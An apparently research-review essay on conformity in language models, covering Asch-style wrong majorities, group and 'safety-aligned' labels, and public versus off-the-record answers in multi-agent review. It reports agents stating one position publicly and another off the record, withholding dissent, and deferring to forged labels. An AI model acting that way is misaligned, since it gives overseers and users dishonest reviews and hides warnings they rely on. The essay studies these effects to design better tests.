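Liu and colleagues suggest that seven people all misplacing New York looks like a trick, and that one exception makes the group seem genuine. This is plausible, and it would explain why conformity rose even when the exception was an answer of "do not know". But a right answer should remove the suspicion just as well and also point to the truth, so it should raise conformity less than "do not know" does. It raised conformity more in four of the five models, so suspicion can't be the whole explanation. The right answer was also always option A, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of the option letters.

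In BenchForm's Trust setting, a single dissenter made Llama3-70B give up fewer right answers but made Qwen2-72B give up more, 39.9 per cent instead of about 30. The dissenter had been wrong on the earlier questions, while the majority had been right. A reviewer that went by past accuracy would have good reason to ignore the dissenter, and might even treat its disagreement as evidence for the majority's answer.

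Model size probably explains much of the conflict. Bellina and colleagues report the effect of mixed answers for a 32-billion-parameter model, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* also found that a dissenter helped models of about that size. How often a model follows a unanimous group also matters. Some image models did so almost every time, so a dissenter had plenty of room to help, but GPT-4 never followed Liu and colleagues' unanimous group, so a dissenter could not have helped it.

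The studies also differ in how much dissent they introduced and how they measured its effect. In the text study, *LLMs Trust Their Own*, one answer in seven was right, or 14 per cent of the group, compared with 20 per cent in the image study by Bellina and colleagues. The image study also recorded probabilities, whereas the text study recorded only the most probable answer. If a dissenter lowered the probability of the wrong answer from 90 to 60 per cent, the image study would show a large effect, but the text study would show none because the model would still give the wrong answer.

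When Zhu and colleagues added a participant who gave a wrong answer different from the majority's, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 followed the majority much less often. But a model that adopts the dissenter's answer is still wrong, even though it no longer counts as conforming. A tester should therefore report how often the model keeps the right answer as well as how often it adopts the majority's.

No study has varied majority size, task difficulty and dissent one at a time. A tester could start by asking one model the same questions after showing it seven wrong answers from peers, six wrong answers, or six wrong answers and one right one. Comparing the last two conditions would show the dissenter's effect, because both include six wrong answers.

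### Reasoning before answering

In most of these trials, the target model had to answer immediately with a single letter. Letting models explain their reasoning first halved wrong deference to 6.7 per cent in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. It also reduced the risk that a dissenter would increase conformity. No model then conformed more than 1.2 percentage points more often when one participant was right than when none was.

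The improvement did not extend to every case. When four of the seven participants were right, the smallest models chose the wrong minority's answer 9.9 per cent of the time with reasoning and 3.5 per cent without it. Some of these errors may come from the models' own faulty reasoning rather than from the three wrong participants. A model that follows the majority will do well whenever the majority is right, and reasoning may lead a weak model to abandon a correct answer.

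Reasoning can also make a model harder to correct. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites Qu, Fu and Hu, who found that reasoning makes models less likely to accept a majority's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If reasoning halves deference to wrong majorities, that is a clear gain only if the tester has checked that the model still accepts correct answers from a majority as often as before. Rates measured without reasoning remain relevant because companies often limit or skip reasoning to save money.

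### Why these rates can't be compared with Asch's third

*LLMs Trust Their Own* compares its results with a figure of 32 per cent from Asch's 1951 report and concludes that models conform less than people, except on tasks that are difficult for them. This exception undermines the comparison because the same model could conform almost never on one task and more than 60 per cent of the time on another, so the average depends on which tasks the researchers included. Other published rates range from zero, for GPT-4 on familiar facts, to ten errors out of ten, for GPT-4o on children's drawings.

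Asch's question was easy for nearly everyone he tested, so his conformity rate reasonably summarised how those students behaved. The same task is not as easy for models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the lines were rows of equals signs, and models with up to 4 billion parameters, working alone, picked the right one only 48 per cent of the time. Researchers can filter out the questions the models got wrong, but the remaining right answers are still less secure than a person's judgement of two lines that differ by an inch.

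The average conformity rate depends as much on which models are tested as on which questions they are asked. One model with 3 billion parameters conformed 40.8 per cent of the time, and excluding it lowers the average from 13.3 per cent across 12 models to about 10.8 per cent across 11. Asch's average came from 123 students and gives some evidence about similar students, but the 12 models are simply those the researchers chose to run. Adding three small models could raise the average even if no model's behaviour changed.

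The studies also measure conformity differently. BenchForm counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one, *LLMs Trust Their Own* counts only moves to the majority's answer, and Bellina and colleagues average probabilities. It is therefore safest to compare conditions for the same model on the same questions.

### Populations that follow their own majority

The peers in an Asch trial give scripted answers and never change their minds. *LLMs Trust Their Own* defends this setup because other agents reach a model only as text, so a scripted answer looks the same to it as a live one, and a script keeps every trial identical. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues instead that a target agent should work out the group's opinion by talking to live agents. Scripts are better for measuring how one model responds to a fixed majority, but they can't show how a majority forms.

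*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), a news report from August 2026, described groups of agents that reached agreement without being told to. The original paper is *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), and a revised version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

De Marzo and colleagues gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions at random. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. Each agent had about ten turns. Groups of 50 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

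One formula describes nearly all the models. Let m be the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the larger side. Suppose 40 of 50 agents have the first opinion, so that m is 0.6. If β is 0, the next agent in effect tosses a coin. If β is 1, it joins the majority 77 per cent of the time, and if β is 3, it does so 97 per cent of the time.

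The formula also shows when a group can agree. If one side has a small lead m, the agents' new choices produce an average lead of about βm. The lead grows if β is above 1 but shrinks if β is below 1, leaving the group divided. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In most models β gets smaller as the group gets larger, so each of these models has a group size beyond which full agreement becomes unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. This is consistent with the Asch trials in which larger majorities had more influence, because each participant added in those trials joined a unanimous group, whereas β measures the response to a given lead.

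No agent in this experiment could be wrong, because neither opinion was better. Following the majority is a sensible way to settle an arbitrary choice, such as which of two equally good file names to use, and it gives no reason to expect that agents would defer to a wrong majority when a question has a correct answer. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the published paper, warns that agents can unanimously make wrong decisions, but the experiment did not test that.

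Dolan reports that De Marzo and other researchers ran a follow-up study in which they gave nine models 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy, where the models had preferences. Groups of 50 agents often settled on a position that their members would have rejected individually, because early choices happened to create a majority for it. A few agents programmed never to change their minds could also win over the rest, and the group kept its new position after the researchers removed those agents. In a review discussion, a wrong verdict could similarly persist after the reviewer who introduced it had left.

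## Whether models follow other AI systems more than people

In most of the trials described so far, the prompt called the peers "participants" and gave no other information about them. A review pipeline often gives more, such as whether a comment came from a person or an AI system. Suppose four AI reviewers approve a code change and an engineer correctly objects that it contains a bug. If the model making the final decision trusts other AI systems more than people, it may approve the change because the objection came from a person.

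### Group membership in human experiments

People conform much more to a majority from their own group. *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) repeated Asch's line task with confederates introduced either as psychology students, like the subjects, or as students of ancient history. When subjects answered in public, they followed the wrong answers of the supposed psychology students on 58 per cent of trials and those of the supposed history students on 8 per cent. When they answered in private, they followed their own group less, on 33 per cent of trials (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, 2018), and the other group more than they had in public.

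Subjects may also have thought that psychology students would be better at a psychology experiment. Ušto, Drače and Hadžiahmetović (2019) raise this objection in *Replication of the "Asch Effect" in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, and tried to avoid it by varying the confederates' supposed ethnicity, which has nothing to do with judging lines. Bosniak students in Sarajevo followed a wrong majority on 52 per cent of critical trials when the five confederates were supposedly Bosniaks, and on 16 per cent when the same five were supposedly Serbs. When the experimenter mentioned no ethnicity, the rate was 35 per cent, but most participants in that condition were not Bosniaks, so this figure is less comparable with the other two. The researchers acknowledge that the war of 1992–95 may have left hostile attitudes, which could explain the low figure for supposed Serbs better than ethnic difference alone.

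Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, explains such results with self-categorization theory, according to which people expect members of their own group to see things as they do, so disagreement within the group makes them doubt their own judgement. Following one's own group can therefore be informational as well as normative influence, and when a label changes a model's answers, the change doesn't show which one caused it. Similarity is a poor reason for one language model to trust another, though, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

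### Giving the model a group

*LLMs Trust Their Own* applied this design to 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Its basic trial, with seven wrong peers and no labels, gave an average wrong-deference rate of 13.3 per cent. The researchers then added one sentence that assigned the target model to a group, and put a group label beside each peer's answer. They used three pairs of groups:

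- AI and human: the prompt described the target model as an AI assistant and the peers as AI assistants or human participants.
- Model family: the prompt named the target model's real family and described the peers as models of that family or as GPT models.
- Colour: the prompt assigned the target model to Group Blue and the peers to Group Blue or Group Green, without explaining the division.

The table shows the wrong-deference rates, in per cent, when all seven peers came from one group.

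| Pair of groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Model family | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Colour | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| Average | 16.7 | 7.6 |

The models followed AI peers more often than human peers, by 5.6 percentage points. Labelling peers as AI raised the rate above the 13.3 per cent seen with unlabelled peers, while labelling them as human made no difference beyond what chance could explain. The researchers suggest that training may have taught models to take human opinions seriously, or that models already assume unlabelled participants in a study are human. The second explanation is simpler, and it would mean that the models treated the unlabelled peers as human too.

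With the other two pairs, most of the difference arose because models followed the other group less. Colour had the largest effect, although it is unrelated to who is likely to be right, and swapping the two colours changed the rates by less than one point. A general habit of agreeing with people can't explain this, because it wouldn't make a model agree less with Group Green than with strangers.

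The increase for peers of the same family was not statistically significant, but this was because of one unusual model. Llama-3.2-3B conformed by far the most of the 12 models when peers had no label, and it conformed less when they had any label. Excluding Llama-3.2-3B, the increase is 4.4 points and clearly significant. The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the AI and family results, since it described some peers as assistants or models "like you", which could hint that the model should side with them.

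### A dissenter from the other group

In another version, the fourth of the seven peers gave the right answer. Without labels, such a dissenter made almost no difference on average. With labels, the effect depended on the dissenter's group. These are the average wrong-deference rates, in per cent, for the three pairs of groups:

| Wrong majority | No dissenter | Dissenter from the model's own group | Dissenter from the other group |
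|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| The other group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

When an outsider gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong answer more often than when nobody disagreed. Distrust of outsiders can't fully explain this, because a model that ignored the outsider would see six wrong answers instead of seven and should conform about as often as before, or slightly less. Either the models took the outsider's answer as evidence against that option, or the contrast between labels led them to give their own group more weight. Testing an outsider who repeats the majority's answer would help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the disagreement while keeping the contrast.

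The engineer who objects to four AI reviewers is like a human dissenter facing an AI majority. In that case the rate rose from 17.4 to 20.0 per cent, the smallest increase among the three pairs, with a margin of error that puts the increase between almost nothing and five points. *LLMs Trust Their Own* warns that a human correction can strengthen an AI majority's error. The evidence for this is weak, but the human objection also showed no sign of helping when the models answered immediately.

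When the models reasoned first, a human dissenter did lower the rate for an AI majority, from 8.1 to 6.9 per cent. The difference between unanimous AI and unanimous human majorities also shrank to 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that reasoning neutralizes the effect of group membership, but this is too strong for the other labels. After reasoning, models still followed their own family 8.1 per cent of the time and GPT models 4.7 per cent. For colours, the rates were 8.0 and 4.8 per cent. Both differences are statistically significant. The researchers based their conclusion mainly on comparing each group with the unlabelled rate of 6.7 per cent, which gives smaller differences that are harder to detect.

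### Safety labels

The researchers also tested labels that imply how trustworthy peers are, describing them as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" systems, or as "safety-audited" or "unaudited" agents. In the prompt, they told the target model that it had the same credential, told it that it lacked the credential, or left its status out. The table gives wrong-deference rates, in per cent, for models that answered without reasoning, averaged over the two kinds of credential.

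| Target model's status | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5 | 2.9 |
| Not stated | 19.6 | 6.2 |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9 | 11.8 |

These figures can separate the effect of the credential from that of shared membership. When the target model has the credential, both effects favour the credentialed majority, and the gap between the columns is 20.6 points. When it lacks the credential, the two effects oppose each other, and the gap is 7.1 points. If the effects simply add up, the credential accounts for about 14 points and shared membership for about 7. This fits well with the 13.4-point gap found when the prompt leaves out the target model's status.

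A safety audit is weak evidence that a system knows the answer to a physics question, though some distrust of an "unaligned" system is reasonable because it might give wrong answers on purpose. The models also discounted correct answers from peers without the credential. When the target model and the wrong majority both had the credential, one correct dissenter without it raised wrong deference from 23.5 to 35.8 per cent. No peer had to prove its credential, so anyone who could edit the labels could have produced the same effect.

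### Trials in which AI peers had less influence

Bellina and colleagues got a different result with images. They replaced the word "participants" with "scientists", "judges", "policemen", "kids" or "chatbots". Compared with "participants", the scientists, judges and policemen raised conformity by about 15 per cent, averaged over the models, while the kids and chatbots lowered it. They suggest that instruction tuning may teach models to trust humans more than other AI systems, but they didn't test this by comparing models before and after that training.

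Their results agree with those of *LLMs Trust Their Own* on shared group membership and conflict only on the AI label. When they assigned a model a nationality, an ethnicity or a group named after a letter, it conformed more to peers from the same group than to peers from another. The difference reached nearly 60 per cent in some cases.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared how much models follow domain experts, friends and other language models. They gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions and added a sentence reporting one group's answer, such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The sentence gave the number of peers without listing each one's answer, so a larger group did not add repetitions of the answer.

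The next table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer as nine peers. The last column gives the range of the four models' error rates when they answered alone. All figures are percentages.

| Task | After nine wrong experts | After nine wrong language models | Errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 | 10–12 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0 | 15.5 | 4–11 |
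| Moral judgement | 63.9 | 38.7 | 13–38 |

Bajaj and Tiganj did not remove questions that a model answered incorrectly without peers, and on a yes-or-no question any error matches the peers' wrong answer. The table therefore overstates the peers' influence. On reading comprehension, nine language models added about five percentage points to the error rate, while nine experts added about 25. The effect of friends was within two percentage points of the effect of language models on every task.

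Llama's answer probabilities, which Bajaj and Tiganj measured on the reading questions, show a difference between friends and language models that these rates do not. On average, nine wrong friends multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 10, nine wrong language models by about 40, and nine wrong experts by about 2,900. Llama initially gave most of its answers such high probabilities that even large changes in the odds often left the answer the same.

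In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed. The target models changed their answers on only 4 to 13 per cent of questions, depending on the task and the person. When the person was an expert, 81 to 95 per cent of the changes were towards the expert. When the person was a friend, only 28 to 40 per cent were towards the friend, and the rest were towards the language model.

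### Explaining the different results

Part of the conflict may come from whether the prompt told the target model that it was an AI. *LLMs Trust Their Own* did this, but Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts and Bellina and colleagues' chatbot trial did not. A model told that it is an AI assistant may put other AI assistants in its own group, while a model not told this may respond only to the reputation of chatbots. The safety-label results support this explanation indirectly. Telling the target model that it had the credential widened the gap between the two majorities from 13.4 to 20.6 points. This increase of about 7 points is larger than the 5.6-point gap between AI and human peers.

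None of the three studies tested this directly by comparing a model's responses to AI peers and human peers, with and without the sentence about its identity. Even without that sentence, a model trained as an assistant may identify itself as an AI and so still treat the AI peers as its own group.

The status of the people in the comparison explains more. Together, the results suggest that models follow experts and scientists most, and follow other language models about as much as, or slightly more than, they follow friends and ordinary participants. This ordering fits every result except the one for chatbots, possibly because "chatbot" suggests a simpler and less reliable system than "AI assistant" or "LLM" does. Whether a model trusts AI systems more than people is therefore too broad a question. An engineer described in the prompt as a "human participant" may have less influence than one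 described as a "senior security engineer".

Bajaj and Tiganj describe the preference for experts as a bias because they made every group right half the time, but the target models could not have known that. In ordinary life a domain expert is more likely to be right than a friend, so deferring more to experts may be warranted even though it caused errors here. Status can't explain the colour result, because neither colour is more prestigious than the other, so group membership evidently matters as well as status.

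Model size is a less likely explanation for the different results on the AI label. Bellina and colleagues and *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested models in overlapping size ranges, and both included Qwen and Gemma models. Differences in training could matter, but the proposed explanations are too flexible to settle the question. Researchers have cited training to respect human input to explain both why chatbots have little influence and why human majorities keep theirs. A better test would compare versions of one model from before and after that training, using the same labels.

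### How large the effects are

Labels affected the models much less than they affected students. Students' conformity differed between their own group and the other one by 50 percentage points in Abrams and colleagues' study and by 36 in the Sarajevo study. For the 12 models, the average difference was 9 points, and the average difference between AI and human peers was under 6.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* also compares the models' rise from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent with a rise from 32 to 58 per cent in people. But the 32 per cent probably comes from different subjects than the 58 per cent, because the paper also gives 32 per cent for Asch's 1951 experiment, and Ušto and colleagues describe only two groups in Abrams and colleagues' study. The difference between own-group and other-group conformity is therefore a safer comparison.

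The contrast with people is weaker in relative terms, because the models conformed less to begin with. The models followed their own colour about four times as often as the other colour, while the Sarajevo students followed their own ethnic group a little over three times as often as the other. The effect of group membership can also be small in people. In *Peer influence* (Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey, 2013), people's judgements of how many dots they saw matched a group member's estimate 67.8 per cent of the time and an outsider's 65.4 per cent of the time.

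These results may not apply to frontier models, which are far more capable than most of the models in these studies and often reason before they answer. Even among the 12 open-weight models, the four largest followed an unlabelled wrong majority only 2.6 per cent of the time after reasoning, which leaves little room for a label to lower the rate. But the effect could be larger in newer models if developers train them to work in teams and reward cooperation with other agents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines cover which agents' instructions a model should follow, but not how much weight to give another agent's answer when the two disagree.

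No replication with frontier models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The October trial of six such models described the peers only as other participants, so it provides no evidence about the effect of labelling them as AI. Repeating the trial with the peers labelled as AI systems, as ordinary people and as experts would fill much of this gap, if the researchers also varied whether the prompt identified the target model as an AI.

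## Testing for social pressure with public and private answers

Changing the peers' labels can't separate persuasion from social pressure. Asch came closer by having some subjects write their answers privately. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by changing one sentence of the prompt to say either that its peers will see its answer or that they won't. The question and the peers' answers stay the same, so the model has the same evidence in both versions.

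Some studies use "private" to mean that a model answers without seeing any peers. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model decide cases alone, then decide again after reading comments that hinted at a wrong decision. They call the first decision private and the second public. Accuracy fell in all nine models they tested, by 48 percentage points in Qwen2.5 7B. But because the models saw no peers in the private condition, the fall measures the influence of the comments, not the effect of being watched. A test for social pressure must show the peers' answers in both the private and the public prompt.

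### A vote between a banana and an apple

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote in a meeting of 20 participants on which fruit to display in a room. The prompt gave the model a "current private preference", such as the apple, and then reported that several other participants had all said they preferred the banana. The model replied with only its vote. The researchers counted a vote for the peers' fruit as conformity. They ran each condition 120 times for each number of peers and swapped the fruits to cancel out any bias toward one fruit.

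The prompt described a ballot in which each vote was "recorded and visible to all other group members" in the named condition, and a secret ballot in the anonymous condition. Two other comparisons kept the ballot named and added a consequence. In one, the vote either would or would not count in the model's performance review. In the other, the peers were either regular teammates who would keep working with the model or temporary collaborators it would never meet again. A fourth comparison tested informational influence by telling the model that the peers either had or had not seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

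The table shows whether each change made the model vote with its peers more often.

| Model | Named ballot | Performance review | Continuing relationship | Peers have seen the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Yes | Already at 100 per cent | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | Hardly | Yes, strongly | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | No | No | No |

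GPT-5.1, the newest of the six, barely reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote would count in its review. Testing only the named ballot would have made it look insensitive to social context. The continuing-relationship condition is harder to interpret because its prompt also said that the model had worked with these teammates before. People often have better reason to trust the judgement of a colleague they know, so some of the increase in that condition could be informational.

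The 120 runs make the results look more reliable than they are. Bito and colleagues set GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 to give their most probable answer nearly every time, so most runs of the same prompt repeat one result. These runs show how a model responds to one wording of the prompt, but it might respond differently to another wording with the same meaning.

Bito and colleagues also tested whether a speaker's standing in the group matters. They gave the model a record of past meetings in which other participants had backed one speaker's proposals, then told it that this speaker preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models followed this speaker more often than one who did not appear in the record. That could be sensible, since someone whose proposals usually win probably knows what the group likes. A further test introduced a new speaker whose shirt was the same colour as the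 popular speaker's. Three models followed this new speaker more often than one in a different colour, one model did so less often, and two never followed either. These mixed results only weakly support the idea that influence spreads through shirt colour, which is no evidence about fruit.

### One hundred ways to say it

Bellina and colleagues made the same comparison with their image questions about lines, colours and dots, which have right answers. They wrote 100 pairs of sentences, such as "Your answer will be visible to the group" and its negation. For each pair, they added up the probability of a wrong answer over all group sizes and subtracted the private total from the public one. Using many wordings makes it unlikely that one odd phrase produced the result.

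Most of the 12 models conformed more in public than in private. Gemma 3 27B showed the largest difference, nearly 20 per cent. Qwen2.5 32B showed a small difference in the opposite direction, which could be due to chance. It often followed wrong majorities in the other experiments, so its conformity probably has little to do with who can see its answer.

Neither study reports a third version of this comparison in which the prompt leaves out who will see the answer. Without one, we can't tell whether publicity raises conformity or a promise of privacy lowers it. Most review pipelines use prompts that leave this out, so if a promise of privacy does lower conformity, a company could reduce conformity by adding one.

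### From public conformity to social pressure

Bito and colleagues conclude that models exhibit normative conformity. The results support this for most of the models tested, if it means only that models agree more with their peers when those peers can see their answers. Concluding that a model feels social pressure, or even that it is trying to gain approval, requires a further inference.

In the fruit vote, the prompt assigned the model its preference and neither fruit was correct, so a model that switched to the banana made no mistake and gave up nothing it had worked out for itself. Giving way to colleagues over a fruit display is also polite. This objection doesn't apply to the images, because the models had found the right answers themselves. Most still conformed more in public than in private.

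Another explanation is imitation. Models learn from human text, in which people often hide their disagreement when a colleague or employer is watching. A model that plausibly continues the story of a named ballot will therefore tend to conform, whether or not it has anything like a wish for approval. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played roles such as a junior and a senior researcher deciding whether to submit a paper. At each turn, one agent stated its position both to its partner and off the record. The two positions differed 3 per cent of the time in the basic scenarios and 40 per cent when the agent stood to gain by agreeing with its partner or lose by disagreeing. Like GPT-5.1, these agents mostly responded to consequences rather than to visibility alone.

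Some of these agents explained themselves. One said off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" partly to honour its sponsor's influence, although the evidence for a promotion was insufficient. This answer may reflect social pressure, but a model could also produce it by imitating what a person in that role would say. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues therefore decline to treat off-the-record answers as evidence of beliefs or motives. With such a benefit or cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro's public and off-the-record positions differed over 90 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Imitation of human text can't fully explain this gap unless training has changed how readily each model imitates it.

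A model may also treat being told that its answer is public as an instruction. People rarely mention irrelevant facts when they set a task, so a model trained to do what users want could infer from "your name will be visible" that it should cooperate. Mentioning a performance review would be an even stronger hint, since reviews often reward teamwork. Explicit instructions do have this kind of effect. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured how often agents that had privately disagreed with the majority stated its answer anyway. The rate was lowest under instructions to be honest, higher with no instruction, and highest under instructions to value cohesion.

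However, agents don't need to be told to fit in. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) assigned 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompt told them that most others seemed to agree and that they themselves wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of the objectors conformed in public. Without either line in the prompt, the range was still 52 to 92 per cent. Neutral statements counted as conformity, so these figures include agents that merely failed to object. The objections were also assigned, as in the fruit vote.

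Someone running a review pipeline might reply that none of this matters. If a reviewer reports a bug when its answer is hidden but approves the code when the other reviewers can see it, the company loses the warning whatever the cause. Mansuri and colleagues provide a mathematical version of this reply. In their model, a discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent less often than a critical rate,

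c* = γ / (γ + a).

Here, *a* is how often agents that state the majority's answer also adopt it privately. The net correction rate, γ, is how often agents that see dissent move from a wrong answer to the right one, minus how often they move from the right answer to a wrong one. If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the critical rate is about 55 per cent. The formula does not depend on why agents withhold their dissent.

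In an experiment with four models, forcing agents to state the majority's answer whenever they disagreed with it removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them to state their own answer instead increased the benefit only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models already gave much the same answers in public and in private, so they had little unstated disagreement to express.

The reply is right about the harm, but the remedy still depends on the cause. If a model takes a public setting as a request to cooperate, a sentence asking for independent judgement may be enough. If it imitates an employee who fears a bad review, removing the review from the prompt may work better. Hiding the reviewers' answers from one another should help in both cases, but promising a model that its answer will stay private won't help if the others' answers have already persuaded it.

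### Peers who give reasons

A second method tests for persuasion directly. The tester keeps the number of peers and their answers fixed, and varies whether the peers give reasons. If the model is much more likely to change its answer when they do, the content of the reasons is probably persuading it, because the size of the majority hasn't changed.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked five copies of GPT-4o the same questions and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again in three separate conditions. It changed its answer 37 per cent of the time when it only reconsidered, 47 per cent when it saw the others' answers, and 51 per cent when it also saw their reasons. Of the answers that did not change on reconsideration alone, 29 per cent changed when the copy saw the others' answers without reasons, and another 15 per cent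 changed only when it also saw the reasons.

The method can show that reasons add persuasion, as in the 15 per cent, but it can't show that the 29 per cent is social pressure. An answer without reasons is still evidence, especially from a competent peer. Of the 960 changes that make up the 29 per cent, 349 corrected a mistake and 295 introduced one.

In another experiment, Hao and colleagues showed a model a wrong answer from one peer and varied what came with it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted that answer.

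| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that solved nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are not typical, and comparing the columns does not rank the models fairly. Within each column, a plausible argument had the most influence. Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer but DeepSeek less likely, perhaps because DeepSeek treated the lack of an argument as evidence against the answer. The longer messages might also have had more influence because of their length alone.

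*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) included trials in which the model's own information and the group's exactly cancelled out, so neither answer was more likely to be right. Models favoured their own information in a medical task and an investment task but the group's in a legal task with more uncertainty. The study suggests that normative influence may have affected answers in the legal task. But a model that overestimated the reliability of the group's information would behave the same way, so it would be useful to repeat the legal task with both public and private answers.

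### Numbers against more capable models

The reasons given for a view can also compete with the number of agents who hold it. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 2,500 debates on five political questions, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. GPT-4o acted as a neutral moderator and chose the most persuasive debater after each of three turns. The study varied the number of debaters on each side and whether they ran on a larger or a smaller model. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose a debater from the side in favour.

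| Debaters in favour | Debaters against | Turns won by the side in favour (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Two larger | One larger | 63.5 |
| One larger | Two larger | 39.4 |
| One larger | One smaller | 74.3 |
| One smaller | One larger | 39.8 |
| Two smaller | One larger | 42.2 |
| One larger | Two smaller | 66.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the moderator conforms both to the majority and to the more capable side, and that capability matters more. The evidence for an effect of capability is good. Averaged over the two sides of the question, one larger model beat two smaller ones in about 62 per cent of turns. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the models. When Qwen2.5 7B debated Qwen2.5 3B, the side in favour won 85 per cent of turns when it had the larger model and 19 per cent when it had the smaller. In the other three pairings, the difference was between 14 and 25 percentage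 points.

The evidence for conformity to the majority is much weaker. The moderator had to choose a debater, not a side, so if it had picked at random among three equally good debaters, the side with two would have won 67 per cent of turns. With equally capable larger models, that side won about 62 per cent, which is no better than chance. One larger model against two smaller ones would have won 33 per cent of turns by chance, but it won far more.

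Before the debates, GPT-4o already favoured basic income in 65 per cent of trials and opposed it in 1 per cent, so Choi and colleagues gave each side the advantage in turn. Nobody in the debates would judge or punish the moderator, so its choices are weak evidence about social pressure. But they suggest that one strong reviewer with a good argument can prevail over two weaker ones if the deciding model reads the arguments and does not just count votes.

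### Which conditions to run

A tester should use questions that have right answers and that the target model reliably gets right alone. Each sentence about the audience needs many wordings, as in Bellina and colleagues' experiment. The model should answer in the same format throughout, under these conditions:

- Without peers, with a prompt that doesn't mention an audience.
- Without peers, once told that the group will see its answer and once told that it won't.
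- With a unanimous wrong majority and no mention of an audience.
- With the same majority, once with a visible answer and once with a hidden one.
- With the same majority and a visible answer that will count in a performance review.
- With the same majority, a visible answer and a request for independent judgement.
- With the same majority and a hidden answer, but with peers who give reasons.

The conditions without peers matter because mentioning an audience could cause errors by itself. Suppose the model chooses the wrong answer in 4 per cent of hidden trials without peers and 14 per cent with them. In visible trials, it does so in 6 per cent without peers and 24 per cent with them. The majority adds 10 percentage points when the answer is hidden and 18 when it is visible, so visibility increases the majority's influence by 8 points.

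| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The majority has the same influence whether the answer is hidden or visible | The peers' answers persuade the model, or it repeats an answer that appears in its prompt |
| The majority has more influence when the answer is visible | The model responds to its audience, through imitation, an inferred instruction or something like a wish for approval |
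| Visibility alone has no effect, but a performance review does | The model responds to stated consequences, as GPT-5.1 did |
| A request for independent judgement removes the effect of visibility | The model had probably taken publicity as a request to cooperate |
| Reasons increase conformity when the answer is hidden | The content of the arguments persuades the model, or longer messages have more influence |

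Asking for independent judgement does not fully distinguish the explanations, because a person who feared disapproval would also speak more freely after hearing that the group welcomed dissent. The tester could also vary the audience. If the model conforms just as much when only strangers who never saw the peers' answers will read its own, a wish for those peers' approval is an unlikely cause.

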